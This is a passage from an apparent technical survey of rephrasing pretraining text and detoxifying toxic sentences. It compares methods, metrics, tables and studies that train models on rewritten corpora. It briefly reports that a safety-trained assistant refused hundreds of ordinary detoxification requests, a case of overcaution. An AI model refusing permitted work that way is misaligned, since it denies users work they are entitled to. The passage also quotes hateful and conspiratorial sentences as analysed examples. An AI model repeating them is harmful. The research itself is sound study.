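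Rephrasing also lowers the loss on ordinary text, so its benefit can't come only from making the training data resemble the tests. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and measured loss on the Pile and Wikipedia instead of test scores. Mixtures with rephrased text gave lower loss than Common Crawl alone. Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the evaluation texts, so a closer match in vocabulary doesn't explain the benefit.

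Rephrasing also repeats facts in varied wording. A model that sees the same sentence twice can lower its loss by memorizing its exact words. If the second version is worded differently, memorizing the first helps less, and the model benefits more from learning the fact itself. The *BeyondWeb* experiments fit this account. A model that saw 10 billion tokens of good web text twice scored 45.5%, while one that saw the text once along with a rephrased version scored 49.2%. Maini, Seto and colleagues tried cruder ways to vary the text, replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random, and both gave much worse perplexity than rephrasing.

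DatologyAI's comparison of four rewriters with 7 to 14 billion parameters gives no sign that rephrased text helps mainly because the rewriter adds knowledge of its own, though this is possible. If it were the main cause, more knowledgeable rewriters should produce better training text, but the rewriter with the lowest general test scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the most useful text. The four results were within a point of one another, so the ranking itself means little.

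### How large the rewriter must be

Niklaus and colleagues tested this most thoroughly. They had five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 turn the same pages into word problems, then trained models of several sizes on each set. These are the scores for two of them:

| Rewriter parameters | Trained model with 1.2 billion parameters | Trained model with 6.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
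| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter is clearly too weak. Above 1 billion parameters, there is no consistent trend, and most differences are about as large as the variation between repeated training runs (0.16 to 0.49 points).

Other studies found a higher threshold. In *BeyondWeb*, increasing the size of a Llama rewriter from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the score by 1.5 points, and increasing it to 8 billion added another 0.4. Kang and colleagues also got consistently better results with 8 billion parameters than with 3 billion. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than the 8-billion one for question-and-answer text, and worse for Wikipedia-style prose. None of these studies found a consistent benefit above 8 billion parameters, and a developer with limited compute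 can probably use a smaller rewriter.

Harder instructions evidently need a larger, more capable rewriter. With ReWire's prompt, which asks the rewriter to analyze a page and plan before writing, Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 13.72 using a rewriter with 1 billion parameters and 14.58 using one with 4 billion.

A rewriter that follows instructions less reliably can still produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues had two models of the same size, SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, write word problems with solutions. All of the Qwen outputs they checked contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of the SmolLM2 outputs had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text, since 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs in a larger sample began with "Problem:". They also note that SmolLM2's own training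 had included rewriting tasks.

### How much rephrased text to use

Most of the evidence favors keeping some original text. Kang and colleagues found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on Common Crawl. A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times faster with large amounts of data. They put the best share of rephrased text at about 30%, but this figure is approximate because their most fine-grained comparison tested 20% and 50% and nothing in between.

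Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with a much higher share of rephrased text, 60% to 80%, though every share from 10% to 90% beat their baseline. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text that people wrote, which should reward exposure to ordinary web text. Niklaus and colleagues instead used tests made mostly of questions and answers, which their rephrased formats resemble. The effect of leaving out the original text also depended on the format. Word problems did nearly as well without it (15.20 against 15.31), while tutorials did much worse (12.32 against 14.30).

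The quality of the original text in the mix also matters. When Niklaus and colleagues rephrased poorly rated FineWeb pages as tutorials and mixed them with poorly rated originals, the score was 9.63. When the same kind of tutorials were mixed with well-rated originals, the score was 12.99, higher than the 11.82 for well-rated originals alone. So pages that a quality filter would delete can still be worth rephrasing. The argument for rewriting harmful pages is similar, though the problem with a badly written page is mostly its form.

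### Changing form and changing stance

Rephrasing for quality is meant to change a document's form but preserve its content. *KItCAT* (2026) instructs the paraphraser to keep the meaning, every fact, the approximate length and the tone, and to add no outside information. Safety rewriting also changes the document's stance, meaning what the document asserts, approves of or encourages.

A rewriter that followed the KItCAT instructions would preserve the swine flu post's false claim and its contempt for the nurses. Other formats could make the post worse. A list of frequently asked questions, for example, might include "Why did officials stop the program?" with the answer that they had designed the vaccine to kill. FinePhrase may well contain passages like this, because some FineWeb pages are toxic and Niklaus and colleagues state that they did not filter for or against any topic.

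In practice the two kinds of rewriting can overlap, because a rewriter trained as an assistant may correct a text without being told to. Maini, Seto and colleagues saw their largest gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model trained on half of C4 scored 34.1%, and one trained only on rephrased versions scored 44.0%. They suggest that the rewriter had corrected misconceptions, which would be a failure of fidelity in quality rephrasing but is the purpose of educational rewriting. The question-and-answer format may also have contributed at least partly to the gain, since TruthfulQA consists of questions. In a smaller experiment, training on question-and-answer versions gave a score of 43.0%, compared with 36.3% for Wikipedia-style versions of the same text.

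The same paper ends by proposing that developers use synthetic text to build fairness and other desirable traits into the training data, as an alternative way of aligning models with human values. But the findings about quality may not carry over to that use. A small rewriter can be good enough for quality rephrasing even if a third of its solutions are incomplete, because an unfinished math problem does little damage in a large corpus. A rewriter that leaves the correction out of a conspiracy post does more harm, because it repeats the false claims in better prose. The studies of rewriter size also did not test whether a small rewriter has enough factual knowledge to supply that correction.

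The advice to keep original text in the mix is also hard to follow for harmful pages. Toxic pages make up so little of a web corpus that rewriting all of them would leave the overall share of rephrased text far below 30%, but the only original toxic text left would be on pages the classifier missed. Maini, Seto and colleagues found that models trained only on clean rephrased text became worse at predicting messy human writing. A model trained on abuse only in rewritten form could likewise become worse at recognizing it. Keeping the originals would avoid this, but it would also keep the text the developer wanted to remove.

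## Text detoxification: removing toxic wording while keeping the meaning

Researchers began rewriting abusive sentences for social media and chatbots years before anyone rewrote harmful pages for pretraining. Dale (2021), in *Filtering and paraphrasing toxic utterances in dialogue systems*, says the new sentence must be non-toxic in style, stay close to the original meaning and ideally match it, and read as if a person had written it. He adds that the task makes sense only if the original has some non-toxic meaning.

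Text detoxification comes from text style transfer, which rewrites a text in another style, such as a more formal one, while keeping the content. Researchers in the field have never clearly defined where style ends and content begins. Dale shows examples that earlier papers counted as successes, including one that changes "the worst game" to "the best game". That changes the reviewer's opinion, which most readers would call content. The same problem arises in detoxification whenever an insult expresses a judgment.

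Dale considered using detoxification to suggest politer versions of a comment to its writer and to clean up a chatbot's replies. He thought the models of 2021 were ready for the first use, but that filtering still worked better for the second. Rewriting a pretraining corpus resembles the second use, since no author is there to reject a bad suggestion.

### Pairs of toxic and neutral sentences

The simplest way to train a detoxifier is to show it toxic sentences alongside good rewrites. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so for *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite toxic sentences. The researchers took 7,000 sentences of 5 to 20 tokens from each of three sources: Reddit, Twitter and a comment collection published by Jigsaw, a Google company.

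One group of workers rewrote each sentence to sound inoffensive while keeping its meaning. Other workers compared the rewrite with the original and judged whether the two meant the same thing. In a further task, workers checked whether the rewrite still contained insults or swear words. The researchers paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. They collected about 20,000 rewrites of 12,610 sentences, at roughly seven cents per sentence.

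Workers mostly made small edits, 1.36 per sentence on average. In the Reddit data, 28% of the edits removed or replaced a common swear word, compared with 3% in the Jigsaw data, where the abuse depended less on swearing. Some workers overcorrected by replacing neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A detoxifier that learned to do this would make factual reports of violence less clear.

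*MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the procedure to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, and *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, with 1,000 to 1,181 rewritten sentences in each. For *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did the three tasks previously done by crowd workers and produced 8,276 pairs from hate speech.

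TextDetox is a multilingual competition in text detoxification. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an entry that adapted a massively multilingual model to detoxify text in low-resource languages, which have little training data.

### Scoring a rewrite

The standard evaluation has three components. Style accuracy (STA) is 1 if a toxicity classifier accepts the rewrite and 0 if it doesn't. Fluency (FL) is 1 or 0 according to a classifier trained on judgments of grammatical acceptability. Content similarity (SIM) compares the original with the rewrite. A model turns each sentence into a vector, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

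SIM = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The joint score J multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the products over all n test sentences:

J = (1/n) × Σ (STA × SIM × FL)

The insult from the swine flu post can be reworded as a standalone sentence: "The nurses who handed it out were brainless cattle." The table scores four possible outputs for this sentence, using invented but plausible similarity values.

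| Output | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurses who handed it out were brainless cattle. | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| The nurses who handed it out were. | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurses who handed it out did not think for themselves. | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The nurses who handed it out were very helpful. | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

A system that produced these four outputs would have a J of 0.39, but averaging each component before multiplying would give 0.48. Some papers also change the formula. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026), which has a model rewrite its own toxic output, takes the cube root of the product. That would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.79, so its scores aren't comparable with those calculated without the cube root.

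The highest-scoring output in the table is the worst rewrite, because it turns an insult into a compliment. The formula allows this because a compliment is polite and grammatical, and it can share most of its words with the insult, which the similarity score tends to reward. In Logacheva and colleagues' tests, deleting swear words scored 0.93 for similarity, while rewrites that people had written and checked scored 0.77.

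### From word replacement to guided paraphrasing

*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale et al., 2021) presents two methods that need no sentence pairs. The first, CondBERT, edits individual words. A simple classifier weights each word by how strongly it signals toxicity, and the system masks the words with high weights. BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, then proposes replacements. The system penalizes toxic candidates and favors those close in meaning to the original word. It can also fill one gap with several words.

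A classifier that looks at one word at a time would probably flag "brainless" and miss "cattle", which is harmless in most sentences. CondBERT also has to replace the words it removes, and the most natural polite word often changes the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues found that CondBERT changed "your types of examples are idiotic" to "your types of examples are very interesting".

The second method, ParaGeDi, writes a new sentence from scratch. A paraphrasing model reads the original and proposes each next word, while a smaller language model estimates how likely that word would be in toxic text and in safe text. Bayes' theorem converts these estimates into a probability that the text so far is safe, and the system uses it to reweight the paraphraser's proposals:

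p(next word) ∝ p(next word from the paraphraser) × p(safe | text so far and next word)^w

The exponent w sets how strongly safety counts. In an example from Dale's slides, the paraphraser has written "Man, the article was a whole" and gives "trash" a probability of 0.05 as the next word and "mess" 0.03. The small model gives "trash" a probability of 0.05 in toxic text and 0.01 in safe text, and gives "mess" 0.03 and 0.06. If w is 1, toxic and safe text are equally likely beforehand, and the earlier words don't favor either, then "trash" has a 17% chance of being safe and "mess" 67%. Multiplying these by the paraphraser's probabilities gives scores of about 0.008 for "trash" and 0.020 for "mess", so the system writes "mess".

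Because ParaGeDi rewrites the whole sentence, it can change its meaning. In one example, it turned a speaker's refusal to do what he was told into a promise to do it.

Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a model that reads a whole sentence and writes a new one, on their own pairs and compared it with both methods. Six language researchers judged outputs for 200 test sentences, with three researchers assigned to each sentence. The human joint score is the share of outputs that were non-toxic, faithful and fluent.

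| Method | Automatic similarity | Meaning kept, by human judgment | Automatic J | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 0.93 | 45% | 0.46 | 21% |
| CondBERT | 0.77 | 25% | 0.62 | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 42% | 0.62 | 37% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 93% | 0.68 | 76% |

CondBERT matched the human-written rewrites on automatic similarity, yet the judges thought it had kept the meaning in only a quarter of cases. Across the systems, the automatic and human joint scores barely correlated. Human ratings also varied between studies. In the earlier evaluation that Dale presented, judges found that CondBERT kept the meaning 64% of the time and gave it a joint score of 50%. Dale was an author of both studies, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the gap, but different test sentences or stricter judges could.

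### Expert and anti-expert editing

Toxic meaning can also come from ordinary words. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, tried to find it by comparing two models. They fine-tuned one copy of BART on a million harmless comments (the expert) and another on 100,000 openly toxic ones (the anti-expert). MaRCo hides each word of a sentence in turn and has both models predict it from the rest. If the predictions differ greatly, the word is suspect. The distance for word i is

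dᵢ = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for every possible word, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. (The paper calls d the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but that is a different formula.) MaRCo divides each distance by the sentence's average and masks the words above a threshold.

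It then writes the new sentence one token at a time. An unmodified BART reads the original sentence, while the expert and anti-expert read the masked one. The system combines their raw scores for each candidate token before turning them into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

The unmodified model's scores, z, favor copying the original text. The expert's scores, z⁺, and the anti-expert's, z⁻, can override z where they differ strongly from each other. Where they don't, the original word returns, so masking a harmless word usually doesn't change the text.

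Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on posts from a blog where people report slights they have heard. The posts' average toxicity score, measured by Google's Perspective, fell from 0.272 to 0.141, compared with 0.148 for CondBERT and 0.172 for ParaGeDi. MaRCo's advantage was clearer in the human evaluation, where crowd workers across three datasets picked its output as the less toxic about twice as often as they picked either rival's. The workers could also flag bad grammar, but in this comparison they did not judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

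In one case, MaRCo changed the meaning of the original, "I hate living here. There's so many black people around." It deleted "black", which turned a racist complaint into a complaint about crowds.

### Prompted models and reinforcement learning

Large language models can detoxify a sentence from instructions alone. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and report that it beat the best earlier systems on the ParaDetox data when the prompt included a few examples.

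Some models refuse to rewrite toxic text. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 671 ParaDetox test sentences to the safety-trained assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It refused 278 of them when given only instructions, and 213 when also given five examples. A developer rewriting a corpus would have to detect such refusals, or they would end up in the training data in place of the text.

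Large models also tend to rewrite more than necessary. DetoxLLM is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ChatGPT's rewrites. On the ParaDetox sentences, the toxicity classifier accepted 95% of its outputs, but their average similarity to the originals was only 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the smaller BART model trained on ParaDetox's human pairs. Similarity is a poor measure of meaning, as the human ratings show, but a gap that large probably indicates that some meaning was lost. The smaller model can miss disguised spellings. In a test of these in *DetoxLLM* (2024), it copied "rub_ish" and several others unchanged. Another BART model in the same test changed a rude demand for silence into a request to "turn off the computer".

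Yu and colleagues tried to get both politeness and fidelity by training on a reward that combines them:

reward = λ × (probability that the output is non-toxic) + similarity to the original

The weight λ balances the two terms. For each toxic sentence the model writes several candidates. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

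Training makes the candidates with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which helps preserve its grammar even though the reward does not measure fluency.

This stage needs only toxic sentences, but the model first trains on human rewrites. These come from 20% of the ParaDetox pairs, after a filter removes pairs with similarity below 0.5. When Yu and colleagues skipped that first stage, J fell from about 0.68 to 0.53, and the model still refused 99 of the 671 test sentences.

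The complete method raised Llama's J to 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the human-written rewrites. Yu and colleagues conclude that their model outperforms human annotators, but this is too strong because the reward closely resembles two of the three components of J. Training on such a reward should raise J whether or not people would prefer the results. The reward would also favor the rewrite with "very helpful" nurses over the faithful one in the earlier example, if the toxicity classifier rated both equally safe.

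Performance also fell on messier text. The classifier accepted 71% of outputs on a dataset containing web addresses, usernames and emojis, compared with 96% on ParaDetox. Web pages often look more like the messier dataset.

### When the message itself is toxic

All these methods assume that the toxicity lies in the wording. For example, one accepted rewrite in ParaDetox changes "Some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" to "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty". This removes the writer's contempt but keeps the claim about what people believe.

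The other half of the post's last sentence, "They designed that vaccine to kill us," is harder because it contains no rude words. A classifier trained mainly on rude comments might well label it non-toxic, and an unchanged copy would then get the highest possible score, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Softening the accusation to "Some people have doubts about the vaccine" would misreport the writer's claim, and it would also score lower because it is less similar to the original.

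When a sentence is harmful because of what it asserts, rewording can't remove the harm without changing the meaning. Better metrics and larger models could detect this conflict more reliably, but they couldn't eliminate it.

Logacheva and colleagues expected that some sentences couldn't be detoxified without changing their meaning, so they let workers decline a sentence and give a reason, such as "Removing the offense will change the meaning". They paid for a refusal only if at least one other worker also declined the sentence. One of their examples of such a sentence is "wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists". Workers declined some sentences as toxic in content, including a claim that feminists can't be good mothers or wives.

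71% of the Reddit sentences received an acceptable rewrite, but only 44% of the Jigsaw sentences did. The rest include sentences whose toxicity couldn't be separated from their meaning, sentences that workers found meaningless or harmless, and sentences whose rewrites failed a check. Still, the low yield on Jigsaw fits the finding that its abuse depends less on swear words.

The workers didn't always agree with the researchers about what is toxic. They declined to rewrite some sentences because they saw no toxicity in them, including "you people complete lack morals" and one that tells its reader he is implying that women should avoid all Black men. Without context, the second may be an objection to racism rather than an example of it.

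Researchers manually cleaned the ParaDetox test set to remove sentences that can't be detoxified. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* covers only vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hate toward people or groups. These choices are reasonable for a rewording task, but they make a high score on such data weak evidence of how a system would handle a racist essay or a conspiracy post.

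Studies that do rewrite such sentences often change the message without acknowledging it. Hallinan and colleagues present "Just talk like a good person" as a successful rewrite of "Just talk like a white person", though this replaces advice based on a racial stereotype with advice about character. They concede that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate, and that trying to separate them may play down what marginalized groups say.

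The instructions that Yu and colleagues give their models contain the same conflict. The models must remove all "politically sensitive material" but also preserve the original viewpoint, which may be impossible for a political comment. In one of the prompt's examples, a sentence accusing the Catholic Church of welcoming an unrepentant rapist more readily than a married gay man becomes "The church is full of unrighteous people". This drops the specific criticism and insults the whole church instead. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles implicit toxicity poorly, and blame this mainly on the lack of such examples in the training data. More examples might help a model notice the implied meaning, but someone would still have to decide what the rewrite should say.

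In a pretraining corpus, detoxification suits crude comments that also contain a usable claim, which a model trained on the rewritten text would still see. If the claim itself is hateful or false, the developer has to choose whether to delete it, keep it with an added comment, or use educational rewriting, which openly changes the message.

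## Training models on detoxified corpora

Sentence-level tests can show that a rewrite is polite and close to the original, but finding out what a model learns from thousands of rewrites requires training one on them. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at the Chinese Academy of Sciences fine-tuned existing models on detoxified text, and a group at Cambridge pretrained small models from scratch.

### Google DeepMind's detoxified 4chan posts

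Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, wanted to make more text usable for training, including user-generated text that developers avoid because it contains abuse or private information. They define the task for any kind of unwanted content. Let h(y) be 1 if a text y meets some criterion, such as low toxicity, and 0 if it doesn't, and let Δ(x, y) be the distance between an original document x and its rewrite y. For every document x, the rewriter should find the y that

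minimizes Δ(x, y) subject to h(y) = 1

A document that already meets the criterion should therefore stay as it is. The developer chooses h and Δ, so the definition doesn't settle what to do with a sentence whose claim is the harmful part. The researchers don't compute Δ in the experiments. They prompt the rewriter to keep as much detail as possible, and they measure toxicity afterwards.

Researchers sampled 100,000 threads from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racist and sexist posts, and took one message and one reply from each. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrote every pair and, for comparison, invented 100,000 online conversations. The mean toxicity score from Google's Perspective fell from 0.19 for the original posts to 0.13 for the rewritten ones, just below the 0.14 for the invented conversations. The starting score is low for such a board, so the average could not fall far. The invented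 conversations cover harmless topics like geocaching and estate sales, so 0.13 is probably close to the lowest average that casual conversation can get.

Perspective rates a text's tone but not its accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, an abusive post claims that no leftist in England voted for Brexit, and the rewrite repeats this false claim as a plain statement. In another, a user accuses someone of wanting foreigners to swarm the country. The rewrite nearly reverses the meaning by having the user politely observe that the other person seems concerned about immigration.

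To test whether the rewritten posts still carried information, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Flash 8B, a smaller model, on them and gave it 5,000 quiz questions based on facts in the original posts. It answered 92% correctly. According to aicatnews' *Generative Data Refinement*, a third-party summary of the paper, the model had scored 88% before fine-tuning. If that figure is correct, the model could already answer most of the questions, and fine-tuning added about 200 correct answers. The high starting score is plausible because the questions include which restaurant has a Grand Slam menu and whether California has good weather.

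The quiz also can't show much about what the rewriting lost, because it measures only how well the rewrite kept the facts that Gemini had noticed. A single prompt told Gemini to list the true facts in a pair of messages, turn each one into a question, and then rewrite the messages while preserving those facts. Any fact Gemini overlooked would be missing from the quiz and might be missing from the rewrite too.

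Jiang and colleagues do not report results for a model fine-tuned on the original 4chan posts, which would have been a useful comparison, but the same paper includes one for private data. They used descriptions of invented companies, in which the current chief executive's name was public and the next one's was private. A model fine-tuned on the raw descriptions answered 32% of the questions about public facts and 26% of those about private facts. After a rewriter had replaced the private names, the figures were 25% and 0%, so the rewriting removed the private facts but also reduced the model's recall of the public ones.

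The fine-tuned model also picked up the users' way of writing. When Jiang and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge whether each response came from an AI, 31% of the fine-tuned model's responses passed as human, compared with 4.2% of the original Flash model's. This fits the instruction in the rewriting prompt to preserve the messages' "colloquial flavor". The model may also have learned the board's hostility. The paper's introduction states that models can learn from refined data without producing toxic content, but the paper reports no toxicity scores for the fine-tuned model's responses.

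Rewriting real posts one at a time evidently keeps their range of subjects, even when it distorts what individual posts claim. Text that a model writes from a general prompt tends to return to the same subjects and phrases. The researchers compared random pairs of texts within each dataset, scoring how many two-word sequences they shared. The average score was 0.0037 for the original posts, 0.0038 for the rewritten posts and 0.012 for Gemini's invented conversations. On a map of the texts by meaning, the invented conversations formed dense clusters, while the rewritten posts were spread out much like the originals.

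### Suppressing the words that a toxic model prefers

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, measured how toxic a model's output is after training on detoxified text. Their method, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), begins by prompting a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite harmful content as acceptable content.

Because the rewriter may still choose toxic words, the system also intervenes as it writes. The researchers fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on the original hate speech, which makes it good at predicting hateful wording. At each position, the system compares this toxic model's probabilities for the next token with the rewriter's. The overall difference between the two distributions, δ, determines the strength of the intervention, α:

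α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the models agree, α is 0, and it approaches 1 as they diverge. The system then picks out the tokens that the toxic model favors most strongly compared with the rewriter. Their number is α times the size of the vocabulary, but at least 10 and at most half the vocabulary. It lowers the score of each of these tokens:

new score = rewriter's score − α × |toxic model's score|

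For example, if δ is 0.5, α is about 0.29. A slur that the toxic model scores at 15 would lose about 4.3 points, making it roughly 75 times less likely relative to tokens the system leaves alone. MaRCo, the expert and anti-expert method, also subtracts a toxic model's scores, but does so for every token. Shao and colleagues restrict the subtraction because broader suppression often removes informative words and produces incoherent text.

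The rewriter produces 18 candidates for each text, three at each of six temperatures (settings for how random the choice of words is). The system keeps the candidate with the highest value of

score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

A classifier called Detoxify measures toxicity, similarity is again a cosine, and λ is 0.5. A candidate with a toxicity of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.95 would score 0.875, while one with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.70 would score 0.84. This step can therefore choose the more toxic of two rewrites if it is closer to the original.

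Some of the rewrites keep the hateful message. In one, a sentence that uses a slur to say that Jews are in charge becomes "the Jews have taken control". In another, a threat to stab a Muslim family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly".

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the detoxified text and had each one continue prompts from ToxiGen, the set about minority groups, 25 times per prompt. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations gets a Detoxify score above 0.5. For GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, it fell from 0.54 without treatment to 0.18 after fine-tuning. The abstract describes a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best rival methods. The table gives results for prompts about the kinds of hate that the training data covered.

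| Model | Untreated | Best rival method | HSPD | Change in MMLU score with HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −1.0 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | −1.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −2.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −2.9 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −3.0 |

The training also lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about people with disabilities, a group that the researchers had left out of the training data.

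These reductions are large, but the metric probably exaggerates them. After HSPD, the variety of word pairs in GPT2-XL's continuations fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. A model that repeats itself has fewer separate chances to produce something toxic in 25 tries. If each continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, 25 independent continuations would include a toxic one 53% of the time, compared with 26% for 10. The rate of words typical of the hate speech fell by 40%, less than the two-thirds drop in toxicity probability. That word count is also crude, because Shao and colleagues generated the list automatically and it includes "think" and "know". Another problem is that Detoxify both helped to choose the training texts and judged the models.

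In a simpler setup with one candidate per text, training GPT2-XL on rewrites from the prompt alone gave a toxicity probability of 0.48, and adding the decoding rule lowered it to 0.26. For the larger models, the prompt accounted for most of the reduction. Prompt-only rewrites gave 0.25 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.19 for OPT-6.7B and 0.18 for Falcon-7B, not far above the full method's scores. On LLaMA2-7B, ordinary contrastive decoding, an older method that contrasts two models' scores, scored 0.15, slightly better than HSPD.

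Shao and colleagues present the detoxified corpus as ready for pretraining, but they only used it to fine-tune models that were already pretrained. Each model was fine-tuned on 640 short, detoxified texts from a hate speech dataset. Shao and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the original hate speech or on 640 ordinary harmless texts. Without the second comparison, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from detoxified hate speech and how much would have come from brief fine-tuning on any polite text.

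### Rewriting against deletion in pretraining

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) pretrained models from scratch and directly compared rewriting with deletion. BabyLM is a research competition for models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 13. The corpus includes transcripts of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Their models resemble BERT, but a training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

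Even in this corpus, two classifiers flagged 3.39% of sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the label for the vast majority. They then trained one model on a version of the corpus in which Llama-3.3-70B had rewritten the flagged sentences without changing their meaning. They discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it couldn't detoxify. They trained a second model on the corpus with all the flagged sentences removed.

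The main outcome was social bias. Two tests measure it by giving a model pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and counting how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical one. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Other tests covered grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

Rewriting slightly improved performance and barely reduced bias. Deletion reduced bias clearly and slightly lowered performance.

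Deletion also makes the corpus smaller, which could itself affect bias. Among the 25 models that Trhlik and colleagues examined, the better-performing ones tended to be more biased, so a model might become less biased simply by learning less. To check this, they trained another model after deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences instead. Its performance fell as much as that of the model trained without the toxic sentences, but its bias did not fall nearly as much. This supports their conclusion that removing toxic text reduced bias, while losing text of any kind lowered performance.

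They suggest that rewriting did little for bias because Llama brought its own style and biases into the corpus. That is possible, and they could have tested it by having Llama rewrite an equal number of harmless sentences. A simpler explanation is that Llama was told to preserve meaning. A faithful rewrite of a crude, demeaning claim about women removes the crude language but keeps the claim, and a stereotype test measures that kind of association. The HSPD rewrite about Jews taking control would be no better than the original on such a test.

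Both explanations rest on a difference that Trhlik and colleagues measured from one run per model. They ran a different experiment, which balanced men and women in the corpus, with four random seeds, and the results varied little. The difference between rewriting and deletion is therefore less likely to be noise, but they didn't measure how much results vary between runs for these particular models.

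### How far the results carry over to large models

Of these experiments, the BabyLM study is the closest to what a developer would do. The flagged sentences made up about the same share of its corpus as toxic pages do of the web, and they were mixed in with the rest of the training text. In the two fine-tuning studies, all the new training text was detoxified, and it came last, when it could most easily change a model's style. Those models had also been trained on plenty of abusive text during pretraining. Fine-tuning on polite rewrites may have taught them not to use what they had learned, which is a weaker result than never learning to write abusively.

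Still, the BabyLM models differ greatly from modern language models. Like BERT, they fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, so the study provides no evidence about how readily a model would write abuse. Trhlik and colleagues recommend such models only for finding promising methods, which then need to be confirmed at a larger scale.

The small drop in performance from deletion may also disappear in a large corpus. The BabyLM models go through the same 100 million words about 20 times, so every lost sentence matters, and nothing replaces it. A developer working with web text can replace deleted text with other pages, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The slight gain from rewriting is also hard to extrapolate. Llama-3.3-70B is much larger than the models trained on its sentences, and its cleaner prose may have helped them in a way it would not help a model of its own size.

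Deletion did better on bias in the only direct comparison with detoxification. The 4chan quiz offers weak evidence that detoxified posts are worth keeping for the knowledge they provide, but it included no deletion run for comparison. None of the three studies tested whether a model trained on detoxified text can still recognize abuse, or whether it becomes easier to steer away from toxicity, as Li and colleagues' models did after training on original 4chan posts.

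## Rewriting harmful documents as educational text

Unlike detoxification, educational rewriting is meant to change what readers learn from a harmful page. In the main experiment, the Safety Pretraining project, Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models partly on rewritten harmful pages. They followed the recipe of SmolLM2, an open model trained on a mix of web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of pages with educational value, so the harmful ones were probably milder than those in a random crawl.

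### From a safety score to a new text

Each page first gets a safety score from 0 to 5, and its treatment depends on that score.

| Score | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| 0 | The original page |
| 1 to 3 | A rewrite for middle school students |
| 4 and 5 | A dialogue in which an assistant refuses a harmful request based on the page, and a moral lesson based on the dialogue |

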